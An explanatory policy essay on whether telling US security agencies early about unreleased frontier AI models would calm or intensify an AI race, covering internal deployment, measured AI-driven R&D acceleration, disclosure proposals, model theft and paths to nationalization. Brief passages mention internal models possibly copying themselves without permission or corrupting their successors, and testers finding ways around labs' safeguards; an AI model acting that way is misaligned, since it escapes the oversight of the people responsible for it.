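# Would telling security agencies early about unreleased AI systems slow an AI race or speed it up?

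## What is early visibility, and which race might it change?

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that develop the most capable general AI models. They train a model, test it and usually sell access to it some time later. Their own staff can use it in the meantime, and a lab may decide never to sell it. Early visibility means that government gets reliable information about these unreleased systems while there is still time to act on it. The question mainly concerns security agencies, meaning a state's defence and intelligence bodies. In the United States these are chiefly the Pentagon, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

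People who work on AI policy disagree about whether the competition to build powerful AI systems would become calmer or speed up if these agencies learned of the systems early. The question is current in the United States, where the president issued an executive order on frontier models in June 2026.

### Why progress can stay inside a lab

Internal deployment is a lab's use of a model for its own work, including AI research, before or without public release. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), from the safety organisation Apollo Research, define it as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) prefer to define it by task, so that a model counts if it does work that shapes the lab's own research or infrastructure, even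 if outsiders can use it too. The difference matters for regulators, but early visibility mostly concerns models that outsiders cannot use.

When a model is released, customers report its faults, researchers probe it, journalists write about it and competitors measure it against their own. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that internal use produces none of these signals, so outsiders learn only what the company chooses to tell them. The internal version may also differ from anything on sale. Labs often remove safeguards used in the public version, and they can give a model the power to change code or start training runs. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic concedes that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development. *When AI Builds AI* (January 2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University,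 describes the existing evidence on that point as almost wholly dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies.

The hidden part matters because labs use these models to help build the next ones. Building a frontier model takes engineering (writing code, running the machines) and research (choosing experiments, reading the results). A model good at this work shortens the time to its successor. If the successor is better at the same work, it shortens the next round further. Stix and colleagues call this a "winner takes all" dynamic, since the lab furthest ahead has the best tools for getting further ahead. They also expect labs to hold back releases for competitive gain, which would make the leader's progress harder to see as its lead grew.

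Anthropic says that Claude, its family of models, wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September, the company published a second figure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Anthropic measured both numbers itself. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that labs have no standard method for such figures and that using AI to rate AI's work carries a risk.

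Neither figure measures how much faster the research goes. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, tried to measure this in an 11-week study of Anthropic's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have grown about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that it did not come from faster growth in training compute. This is better evidence than a company's word, but it is still limited because the data and the benchmark index were Anthropic's. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

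The study also shows how much AI progress can go unseen before models are released. METR's data covered three unreleased models whose training ended between July and October 2026. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the underlying pace had not changed, apart from one jump. That argument no longer works once the internal models are included.

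As a rough calculation, suppose two labs are level in January, and one then advances at 1.9 times the old pace while the other keeps to it. By the end of June the faster lab has made more than eleven months of progress at the old rate, which is a lead of over five months. If it has released nothing, outsiders have little reason to suspect this. The lead would be smaller if the second lab also sped up. Rivals use their own models for research too, and OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028. Bottlenecks may also slow the faster lab. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported in June that human code review had become the constraint at Anthropic. METR saw no significant bottleneck to further progress in the next 12 months, but was not confident of this. A lab could therefore move far ahead before any release, but it is uncertain whether one will.

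### Informing, overseeing and commanding

Discussions of government and AI often confuse three things a state might do. Informing means that officials receive facts about a system. They may use their existing powers to act on those facts, but they gain no new authority over the lab. Overseeing means that officials can check the facts themselves and, if the work breaks a rule, require changes or stop it. Commanding means that officials decide what the lab builds, for whom, and how soon.

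California's 2025 law SB 53 requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models. Kwon and Casper note that the law contains no mechanism for independent verification, so this is little more than informing. They contrast AI with nuclear power, where federal inspectors exercise oversight by working on site and seeing monitoring data in real time. The full form of command is nationalization, in which the state owns a lab or directs its work. Under soft nationalization, the lab stays privately owned, but the state gains much of the same control through contracts, security rules, board seats or legal orders.

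The three are easy to confuse because one law can authorize more than one of them. The Defense Production Act (DPA), a US law of 1950, lets the president both collect information from private industry for national defence and direct that industry. A lab that receives a request for data under such a law may reasonably wonder whether the government will also use its power to direct the lab's work. But a state can know a great deal about a company without running it, and much of the disagreement about early visibility is about how likely that knowledge is to lead to control.

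The definition of early visibility requires reliable information because a report can inform officials and still mislead them. Anthropic published a risk report in August 2026. METR, which also saw a private version and other internal data, judged that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Officials who had read only the public version would have been better informed than before but still somewhat misled.

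The effect also depends on which facts are shared and with whom. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's study by saying that explaining the cause of the speed-up would give others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). But one can report how fast a lab is moving without revealing its methods. Charnock and colleagues suggest that labs share figures such as a large shift of computing power towards internal use with regulators in private, because competitors might feel compelled to accelerate if the figures were public.

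Even within government, it matters which agency is told. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian body in the US Department of Commerce, tests AI models and does not build weapons. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI have already given it access to non-public versions of the classifiers that guard their models. Giving the same access to the Pentagon, which does develop weapons, would be a different step.

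### What "early" can mean

There are at least four moments at which a lab might tell the state about a model, and they give officials different things.

At the start of training, a lab can report its plans and the computing power it intends to use. This leaves the most time to act, but nobody yet knows what the finished model will be able to do.

A capability threshold ties the report to something the model can do, or to an effect it has. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own set of safety rules, contains one for "dramatically accelerated progress". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out its two conditions. Progress must have reached, or the company must expect it to reach, twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the automation of research must be a plausible cause. Anthropic told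 investors in November 2026 that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its study, thinks the same evidence shows that Anthropic has already passed it. A similar disagreement appears in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold. A threshold gives early notice only if someone applies it promptly, and a lab that applies its own threshold has some room to do so late.

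First internal use may be hard to date, though it sounds like a cleaner trigger for telling agencies. Anthropic has said that staff widely used Mythos, one of its models, during the later stages of its development, so use began before the model was finished. Kwon and Casper write that internal systems change continuously, with no customers to demand stable versions, and it is unclear which change should count as a new system.

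A rule requiring notice shortly before release is the easiest to enforce, since releases are public, but it also informs the government latest. The oldest of the three unreleased models in METR's study finished training in July, and a government relying on this rule would still have been waiting for notice in November. If a lab only ever used a model internally, the government would never be notified.

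### Two races and four yardsticks

The word "race" covers two contests. The race between labs is competition among companies to reach a capability first, with pressure to spend less on safety. The race between states is the same competition among governments, chiefly those of the United States and China. The two overlap, since Chinese companies compete in both, but the same step could slow one and speed up the other. For example, the US government might learn that two American labs are close to the same breakthrough and merge their projects under military security rules. Those labs would stop racing each other, but the Chinese government would then face a state programme instead of two companies, and it might respond by enlarging its own programme.

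So a bare claim that early visibility "slows the race" is too vague to test. Four yardsticks make it more definite.

One measure of an AI race is the pace of capability gains, which METR estimated at 1.9 times the earlier rate. Another is the effort spent on safety. Anthropic reported that about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development in one week of July 2026 went to safety work, according to Mint. The company calls its figures conservative and warns that compute is an imperfect measure, because some safety research depends more on people than on chips. A third is the number of competitors close to the front. It is the hardest to interpret, because having fewer rivals might reduce the pressure or might intensify competition between those that remain.

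The last measure is militarization, which is how far a lab's aims, customers or secrecy rules have shifted towards military and intelligence needs. It cannot be expressed as a percentage, and the evidence has to come from contracts, classification rules and who sets the research priorities.

In the narrow sense, the speed of a race is how quickly AI capabilities improve. But most advocates of slowing down don't mean a slower race in which labs also cut their safety work or take direction from the military. The merger in the example above would reduce the number of competitors and increase military direction, but it could speed up or slow down the race and make safety better or worse.

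Supporters of early visibility argue that surprise drives governments to panic and start crash programmes. They say a state that knows what AI systems its labs have can check the labs' safety measures, ask for delay when warranted and make informed decisions about rivals. Proposals for sharing information are mostly meant to make this possible.

Their opponents argue that security agencies that see a powerful system early will want to use it, control it, or make sure no foreign rival builds one first. They expect early disclosure to lead to a government takeover or pressure to move faster, and they think labs that foresee this will disclose less.

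## Why do some people expect early visibility to slow or steady the race?

The case for early visibility consists of four separate arguments, about surprise, the need to slow all the labs at once, mistaken beliefs about rivals, and theft. Each depends on different information reaching different officials, so someone can accept one and reject the rest.

### Warning and panic

In *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI*, the American law scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) worry that labs may not disclose what their internal models can do. Officials then don't know how capable the most advanced models are, and a sudden announcement can catch them unprepared. Frazier and Rozenshtein propose a quarterly survey of frontier labs under section 705 of the Defense Production Act. The survey would cover models that a lab uses only internally, and the government could keep the answers confidential.

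Surprise could speed up the race because many useful responses need preparation. If officials know months ahead that a model can find flaws in widely used software, they can help the firms that maintain the software to repair it first. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) calls the time between a capability's appearance inside a lab and its public release an "adaptation buffer". Officials who learn of the same capability from an attack have no buffer, so they are left with measures they can take in a week, such as a ban, an emergency order or the launch of a crash programme.

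Several people have urged preparation for roughly these reasons. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, fear that disruption from AI will produce a political backlash and poorly reasoned measures, such as broad bans on new data centres. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI wants two things in place before the next major incident: greater visibility into internal deployments and well-defined government powers to respond.

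Delaney and Acharya cite nuclear power as a warning. The accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986 turned the public against nuclear energy. By their account, the resulting rules were so strict that construction of new American plants stalled until 2013. They conclude that the United States should set standards for AI before a crisis forces worse ones. The example does not quite fit the argument from surprise, because federal regulators had licensed Three Mile Island and were familiar with the plant. It supports oversight that prevents accidents more than it supports information alone.

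A quarterly survey could miss a model entirely if a lab began using it just after one survey and announced it before the next. Delaney and colleagues (2026) note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was available inside the company for at least six weeks before its announcement. More can also change in three months when progress is speeding up. A survey would still be much better than nothing, but it would work better with a duty to report big changes as they happen.

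The main difficulty with the argument is that early warning also gives officials time for bad responses. Officials who hear six months early that a lab may soon automate its research have six months to plan a military programme. *Gatekeeping the Frontier* (2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the US government's exclusive early look at some models as part of a wider shift of decisions about who may use them from open politics into national security. So the argument also has to assume that officials with time to think will usually choose something calmer. This is plausible, since most of the milder options are available only to people who start early, but it is a claim about politicians that better information about AI models cannot establish.

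### A brake that no lab can use alone

A lab that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors, so each lab may keep going even if all of them would prefer a slower pace. A promise by one company does little to change this. A government with authority over all the labs could slow them together, but it would need to know when to act, because slowing them too early has serious drawbacks and waiting too long achieves little.

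Labs have accepted part of this reasoning. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a June 2026 blueprint for a federal law, says that no single lab should decide the pace of AI innovation. The company wants elected governments to make such choices with a good understanding of what the models can do. Fist and colleagues argue that only democratically accountable leaders have the legitimacy and power to coordinate a large shift of resources away from risky research.

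Frazier and Rozenshtein propose a fairly modest way to slow the race. Section 708 of the DPA lets the president bring companies together to make voluntary agreements that serve national defence. Labs could use one to agree on when, and under what conditions, none of them would deploy a model with certain capabilities. Competitors who coordinate their releases otherwise risk breaking antitrust law, which limits what they can do through the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit where labs exchange safety practices. Joining a section 708 agreement gives companies a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general, in consultation with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, must first find that no alternative that raises fewer competition concerns could reasonably achieve the agreement's purpose.

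An agreement of this sort would reduce what a lab loses by waiting to release a model, but it might do little about competition between labs to develop models internally. If it covered only release, each lab could keep using its withheld model to build the next one, and the labs would continue competing out of public view.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) go further in *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* Their co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior figures from OpenAI and Anthropic. They want auditors embedded in frontier labs, and labs to report how much of their AI research is automated, how fast capabilities are improving, how they divide research spending, and whether AI systems take part in high-stakes research decisions. A government could use this information to limit how fast capabilities grow, and to monitor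 the most dangerous experiments and shut them down if necessary. These measures act on development itself, so they address the competition that a release agreement would miss.

Fist and colleagues describe an approach in between, in which government would define thresholds at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If a lab crossed one, the government would encourage it to move people and computing power to safety research or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. They say they are not certain that the benefits of such "pacing" outweigh the downsides.

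Critics of the braking argument can accept all of this and point out that a state able to slow a lab can usually speed it up too. An official who learns that a lab is close to automating its research might order it to stop or help it get more electricity, depending on whether the official is more afraid of an accident or of China.

Foreign competition also limits how much one country can slow the race. Fist and colleagues warn that rules on American companies could put them at a disadvantage against Chinese ones unless there is an international agreement, which would require ways for each side to check the other. The argument that early visibility slows the race is therefore fairly strong for labs in one country, but much weaker for states competing with each other.

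### Correcting mistaken beliefs about rivals

Some racing happens because competitors overestimate each other's progress. A lab might hear a rumour that a competitor is weeks away from a breakthrough and cut its own testing to keep up. The competitor might then notice and do the same. If both could see from reliable figures that neither was as close as the other feared, they would have less reason to hurry.

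OpenAI makes a related claim about recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up AI development. It warns that a lack of shared measurements and transparency could intensify competition among developers. The company has its own interests, since its blueprint would also replace state laws on frontier safety with a single federal framework. The claim is still reasonable, because labs with no common way to measure progress have to rely on rumours and each other's marketing.

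Governments can make the same mistake about foreign rivals. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, told the White House in 2025 that national security decision-makers would need timely information about unreleased American and foreign models. It also wanted a technically competent team in government to interpret that information. Fist and colleagues, also at the institute, want the NSA, the CIA and the FBI to devote more of their intelligence collection to Chinese labs, regulators and chip companies. A government needs information about both domestic and foreign models to compare them, and early visibility provides it only for the domestic ones.

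Visibility into American labs alone can still matter. Covino and Delaney's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* cites expert estimates that Chinese AI was seven to ten months behind American AI. If such an estimate rests on released models, unreleased models on either side could change it. If officials learned that American labs had internal models a further four months ahead, with no sign of anything similar in China, the lead would be eleven to fourteen months, and a demand for an emergency programme would look less urgent.

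But accurate information can also be alarming, because sometimes a rival really is close. An official who had judged Anthropic by its public models would have raised their estimate of its capabilities after reading METR's study. In some formal models of races, competitors take more risks when they know each other's positions. Whether correcting people's beliefs calms a race depends on whether they had overestimated or underestimated their rivals, and I don't think there is a general reason to expect overestimates.

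Another problem is that a confidential report can change an official's mind, but the competing lab never sees it and goes on believing the rumour. Publishing the report would inform the lab, though Charnock and colleagues warn that some published figures could make competitors accelerate. An agency could instead tell every lab only that none of them has crossed a certain threshold. If it later stopped giving that assurance, however, everyone would guess that a lab had crossed it.

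The argument therefore applies best to officials with exaggerated fears. It applies much less to a lab with exaggerated fears about another lab, unless an agency is willing and able to pass on some of what it learns.

### Protecting a lead from theft

The security argument starts with the value of internal models to a thief. In *The Hidden AI Frontier*, Delaney and Acharya point out that a rival who steals a released model gets something months old, so a rival who wants to reach the frontier by theft must steal an internal one. When they wrote, the cost of training a frontier model was approaching $1 billion, and training requires chips that American export controls try to keep from China, so stealing a model could be far more attractive than building one. A saboteur would also want access, because tampering with a model that helps train its successors could corrupt them too.

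Competition weakens labs' incentives to protect their models. Delaney and Acharya explain that strict measures, such as networks with no outside connection, are expensive and slow down research. Some security work benefits the whole industry, which tempts each company to leave it to the others. Good security also takes a long time to build, so a company that starts only after a breach is probably too late. IFP describes the same market failure, in which a lab that pays for enough security to stop China's best state-backed hackers risks falling behind the labs that do not.

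RAND, an American research institute, published a scale of five security levels in 2024. The first should stop amateur hackers and the fifth should withstand the most capable attackers in the world. Delaney and Acharya could not determine each lab's exact level, but note that Google described its Gemini 2.5 model as aligned with level two. According to IFP, no AI training data centre had reached level four in early 2025.

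Companies mostly lack security agencies' knowledge of how foreign intelligence services attack. Agencies can share warnings about current methods, simulate a state attack on a lab's systems and help design defences. Covino and Delaney therefore argue that AI companies cannot secure their unreleased models alone. An agency that knows which labs hold the most powerful models can also decide where to send its limited help.

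An example with invented numbers shows why this could affect safety. Suppose a lab's internal model is six months ahead of its nearest foreign rival, and its best public model is three months older than the internal one. Both sides advance at the same speed. The lab pauses capability work for three months to study its model's safety. The table compares this case with two in which the rival steals a model just before the pause and can make full use of it immediately.

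| What the rival steals | Lead before the pause | Lead after three months on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 months | 3 months |
| The public model | 3 months | 0 months |
| The internal model | 0 months | 3 months behind |

The lab can do the safety work without falling behind if it still has its lead. If its internal model is stolen, the same work puts it behind, and its managers will find a pause much harder to defend. The example assumes that a thief gets the full benefit of a stolen model. This may overstate the loss, since the thief still needs chips and people who understand the system. The example could also understate the loss. Delaney and Acharya fear that a stolen model able to automate research would let China use its stronger energy supply to overtake the United States, and the gap would then keep growing.

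A lab could use its three-month lead to get further ahead instead of working on safety, and people who propose better security don't usually claim otherwise. Delaney and Acharya present security partly as a way for the government to win the AI race. I think the assumption that a lab would spend its lead on safety is the weakest step in the argument. Theft would probably make safety work harder, but preventing theft doesn't make anybody do that work. Chan and colleagues also worry that even the prospect of a decisive lead could provoke international conflict.

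Telling agencies also creates new ways for secrets to leak. Delaney and Acharya themselves mention that in July 2025 a member of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency accidentally leaked access to at least 52 internal models of the AI company xAI. They also suggest that security clearances might be appropriate for key staff at some labs. IFP notes that a majority of PhD-level AI researchers in the United States were born abroad, so a clearance rule could exclude many of the people a lab most needs. It would also make the lab work more like a defence contractor, which is one form of militarization.

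This argument may need less disclosure than the others. To help protect a data centre, an agency needs to know roughly how valuable the models in it are, where the lab keeps them and how the lab protects them. It doesn't need a detailed account of what the models can do.

### Who would receive what

In April 2025, Stix and colleagues recommended what they call "targeted transparency." A lab would tell a government agency in detail what its internal models can do, how it uses them and how it controls them. It would make as little of this detail public as possible, because wide publication could feed a race. In high-stakes cases, the agency could veto an internal deployment. Labs and government would also agree in advance on plans for a disaster.

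Stix and colleagues argue that companies could gain from such an arrangement, for example through access to energy and stronger security from the state. These benefits give labs a reason to cooperate before any law compels them, but they could also make labs dependent on the government. A lab that relies on the government for electricity would find it hard to refuse the government's next request, and critics of early visibility would see the exchange as the beginning of soft nationalization.

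Acharya and Delaney's 2025 work puts more weight on protection. *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* recommends that the US government see more of labs' internal systems through expanded evaluations and give the industry intelligence support. Acharya and Delaney worry about theft, and also that the models might copy themselves without permission or corrupt their successors. Their shorter essay, *The Hidden AI Frontier*, would require labs to disclose their most capable internal systems, how they deploy them and how they plan to secure them. CAISI would begin its tests earlier in development.

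The proposals of 2026 are more precise about what triggers a report and who receives it. Delaney and colleagues want developers to write a risk report whenever they internally deploy a substantially more capable or riskier model, explaining why the deployment is safe. Information about threats from the lab's own staff would mainly go to regulators in confidence. According to Fist and colleagues, the FRONTIER Act, a bill of July 2026, would require regular confidential summaries to the Department of Commerce on catastrophic risks from internal use, and notice of critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced a month earlier, would require a report if an internal model showed, unprompted, that it could materially accelerate AI research.

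| Proposal | Main recipient | What the recipient learns | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stix and colleagues | A government agency | Details of internal models, their use and controls | A veto in high-stakes cases; agreed disaster plans |
| Delaney and Acharya | US government, partly through CAISI | The most capable internal models, deployment practices, security plans | Security help; stricter standards for more capable models |
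| Frazier and Rozenshtein | The executive branch | Capabilities of the most advanced models, every quarter | Changes to policy and spending; voluntary agreements not to deploy |
| OpenAI | CAISI | Test results and measures of AI-driven progress | Recommendations, with no power to block a release |
| Fist and colleagues | CAISI, with the NSA helping on security | Risk and incident reports; what staff placed in labs observe | Responses tied to thresholds set in advance |

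### Would the safeguards work?

Sending information to a civilian body such as CAISI is meant to keep military and intelligence agencies from taking over a lab's work. CAISI does not need a model for operations against foreign governments, so it is less tempted to redirect one. Civilian testers have also been useful. Charnock and colleagues report that government testers with access to non-public safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI found ways around them, including some that worked very broadly, and that the companies used the findings to strengthen the safeguards.

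Information given to a civilian agency will still reach national security agencies, however. OpenAI wants CAISI to coordinate with them on what AI progress means, and IFP wanted CAISI's predecessor to report directly to national security decision-makers. Using a civilian recipient probably slows militarization and lets someone outside the Pentagon interpret the evidence first, but it would prevent militarization only with firm rules about what CAISI may pass on. The US executive order of June 2026 offers a weaker barrier because it relies on a classified threshold to decide which models the government previews.

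Fist and colleagues suggest a more promising division of work, in which CAISI would evaluate capabilities while the NSA would help labs secure their networks and track attackers. This fits the argument from security, which depends mostly on the NSA knowing about defences. The separation would be incomplete, since they also want the NSA to tell CAISI how useful AI is in the NSA's own code-breaking and related operations.

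Some proposals limit reports to risk findings and leave out technical details, which should make a leak less harmful and give a rival less to copy. Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting high-level summaries or figures on a common scale. This seems likely to protect research ideas from theft, but less likely to restrain an agency that is eager to use the model. An intelligence officer who reads that a model can break into well-defended networks may want that capability, even if a safety official would take the same finding as a warning.

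Limits on use would address that problem more directly. A law could bar agencies from using safety reports to choose contractors, plan operations or direct a lab's research. The proposals contain surprisingly little on this. Frazier and Rozenshtein would let the government keep survey answers confidential, but that would not limit what officials who see the answers do with them. They expect officials to use the answers to shape policy and allocate resources, which gives officials broad discretion. OpenAI would deny CAISI the power to approve or block a release. This protects labs from one kind of control by one agency, but it also leaves CAISI less able to slow the race. Even a strict limit on use might fail in an emergency, when a president could look for some other legal authority, but people who know the rule could at least see that the purpose had changed.

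Responses agreed in advance are meant to prevent both panic and inaction by officials. Fist and colleagues want CAISI to write guidelines that link a capability or risk level to a specific measure, such as a mitigation or a decision about release. Chan and colleagues recommend emergency plans for cyberattacks, biological threats, labour market disruption, geopolitical instability and loss of control over AI. Such plans plausibly help, because tired people in a crisis tend to use the plan they have. But someone has to recognise the trigger, and the dispute over whether Anthropic has already passed its own threshold for accelerated progress suggests that this can be hard even with good data. Even when a threshold is crossed, Fist and colleagues' plan only obliges the government to consider acting.

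Notifying Congress would guard against a different danger, which is that the executive branch learns of a powerful system and quietly takes control of it or starts a secret programme. Neither Frazier and Rozenshtein nor Delaney and Acharya include this requirement in the disclosures they propose. Chan and colleagues come closer by recommending that branches of government have the means to detect and contest unlawful uses of AI. A duty to inform a few members of Congress within days would make a hidden takeover harder, because people outside the president's control would know about it. It would do less to prevent an open takeover, and members who learned that a rival country was close might demand that the labs go faster.

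## Why do others fear that informed agencies would take over or push labs to race?

The fear that agencies would take over the labs is separate from the fear that they would push the labs to go faster. Both could happen together, but a government could also take over a lab and slow it down, so each fear needs its own evidence.

### From a briefing to ownership

Critics usually fear a gradual takeover rather than a sudden seizure. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) describes a path in which the American government first learns about the labs' work, then sets conditions on training and release, and then brings the labs into classified projects. The government considers a takeover only if those measures fall short or a crisis strikes. Broken into smaller steps, the path goes from a briefing to security rules, military contracts, legal orders and finally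 ownership.

A briefing would lead to security rules if officials learned that a lab was guarding something valuable badly. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) quotes a former executive of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, who thought many members of Congress would want to "shut this all down" if they knew how compromised one lab might be. He meant that they would move the most sensitive research out of the companies. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expects strict rules to include extreme vetting, constant monitoring, work in rooms built for classified material, and less freedom for researchers to leave.

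This step seems likely, though it could take a mild form. A lab that already had good defences would give officials less reason to impose their own. Even Harris and Harris, who want much tighter security, think the government's clearance process takes too long for AI work and prefer private background checks.

Security rules make military contracts easier. A lab that follows them has staff cleared to see secret material, computers on which an agency is allowed to run a model, and new costs that a contract could help pay. The agency also has to want the model, and a briefing about its hacking ability might give it a reason to. The lab can still say no, and its employees may refuse the work. Money also gives the Pentagon less influence over a lab than over an ordinary arms maker. Harris and Harris cite a forecast that the largest cloud companies would spend $300 billion on infrastructure in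 2025, equal to almost a fifth of the federal discretionary budget.

Agencies can reach this step without being told early about unreleased systems, because they can buy models already on sale. Anthropic had put Claude into classified systems before its early 2026 dispute with the Pentagon over two uses the company would not allow.

Governments could move from contracts to legal orders once a military operation depended on a model that its supplier could withdraw. The Cairo Review lists such dependence as one of four triggers for deeper government control. The others are a model that crosses a dangerous threshold, a foreign breakthrough, and a training run or deployment that officials learn about too late.

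The Defense Production Act would probably be the government's main tool for a takeover. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) explains how the government might use it to centralize AI development without buying anything. The president could compel companies to accept defence contracts and control how materials, services and facilities are distributed. If a state project then took most of the available computing power, nobody else could train a frontier model, and the labs would lose their main business even though their owners hadn't changed. She adds that using the Act this way is contested, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

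Congress wrote the Act to help the military get goods and services ahead of other customers, and its powers are limited. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a supplier may turn down a priority order for something it does not provide, unless the department directs otherwise. So the Act fits an order for computing time or access to an existing model much better than an order to remove a model's safeguards or change a lab's research. To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must first find that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that defence needs cannot be met in any other way without serious disruption. But a company might give in before a court tested these limits, because it also needs the government's goodwill for power, permits and exports.

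The law offers the most protection against the last step. The 1950 Act originally let the president requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953. In 1952 President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* that he lacked the authority. Congress could give a future president that authority over AI labs, but the Fifth Amendment would require the government to pay the owners fair compensation. In *Kimball Laundry v. United States* (1949), the Court decided that the Army owed the owner of a laundry it had taken over during the Second World War for lost customers as well as for the use of the plant. On that reasoning, the government would owe an enormous sum for a frontier lab. But the duty to pay would not prevent a takeover, and the two sides could argue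 about the amount long after the government had moved in.

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court considered data that Monsanto, a pesticide maker, had given the Environmental Protection Agency about its products. The Court held that trade secrets count as property. The government could owe Monsanto compensation for disclosing the data or using them to assess a competitor's product, but only if the law had promised confidentiality. A written promise of confidentiality in an early-visibility law could therefore keep a lab's secrets from rivals and might also give the lab a claim to payment if an agency passed its methods to a state project.

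To use invented numbers, if each step had an even chance of leading to the next, a briefing would lead to security rules half the time, to military contracts a quarter of the time, and to ownership about one time in sixteen. If each chance were 80%, it would lead to ownership about 41% of the time. Someone can worry about militarization without expecting ownership, because much of the change would have happened by the time the lab signed its military contracts.

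These figures don't include the most relevant comparison, which is with a government that knows nothing. Learning too late is one of the four triggers. The Cairo Review describes the characteristic American danger as labs keeping their autonomy until a crisis forces the government to intervene in a rush, on an improvised legal basis. Telling agencies early could therefore make gradual control more likely and sudden seizure less likely. Which of these is worse depends on what the state does with its control.

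### The people who want a state project

Aschenbrenner predicts a government AI project by 2027 or 2028 and welcomes it. He expects officials to underestimate AI until something frightens them, such as a model that helps a novice make a biological weapon, or the discovery that Chinese spies have penetrated the labs. He compares this to the Covid pandemic, when the American government ignored the threat for weeks and then spent more than 10% of national output on its response. He expects the leading labs to merge more or less voluntarily under the project, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site.

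He does not expect the government to own the result. He thinks its relationship with the labs might resemble the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or be a joint venture with cloud companies. So the best-known prediction of a takeover mostly goes no further than the contracts and legal orders that the Cairo Review expects.

Aschenbrenner wants the project partly because he thinks private companies cannot keep out a determined foreign intelligence service, and that chief executives should not command what may become the most powerful weapon in the world. He also argues that competing labs may be unable to use part of their lead for safety work unless someone coordinates them. Here he agrees with people who want agencies informed early to slow the race. But he also wants the project to beat authoritarian rivals, and he describes its leader's task as "to build AGI, and to build it fast".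 AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds people at essentially all intellectual work.

His view of timing gives critics some support. He writes that if a project is coming anyway, the government should realise this a couple of years ahead, so that it has time to secure the labs, prepare officials and build a merged organisation that works. So some supporters of early awareness want it because it would make a takeover go better. Others, including most of those who propose reports to CAISI, want oversight that would make a takeover unnecessary, but a reporting law could serve either group.

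The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) proposes a way to speed up AI development that doesn't require the state to own a lab. All twelve members of the Commission, which advises Congress, approved the report. Its first recommendation was that Congress fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Private AI, cloud and data-centre companies would get multiyear contracts. The defence secretary would also give supplies for AI a "DX" rating, the highest priority under federal rules, so that suppliers had to fill those orders first.

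The Commission's case depended on what China was doing. Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI", in remarks carried by ThePrint. But Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for AGI and wanted to put AI to practical use. If he is right, the Commission proposed racing China to a goal China wasn't pursuing, and the programme might have persuaded China to pursue it. Reports from American labs could not have corrected the mistake in that case. The commissioners had received classified briefings that year, but the topics they listed concerned China and its neighbours, not the labs' unreleased models.

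The Commission's recommendation shows that informed people can favour a crash programme, but it isn't settled policy and doesn't show that Congress will pay for one. A year later, the Commission put a new agency for economic statecraft at the top of its list of recommendations, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. Its technology proposal that year centred on quantum computing, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025).

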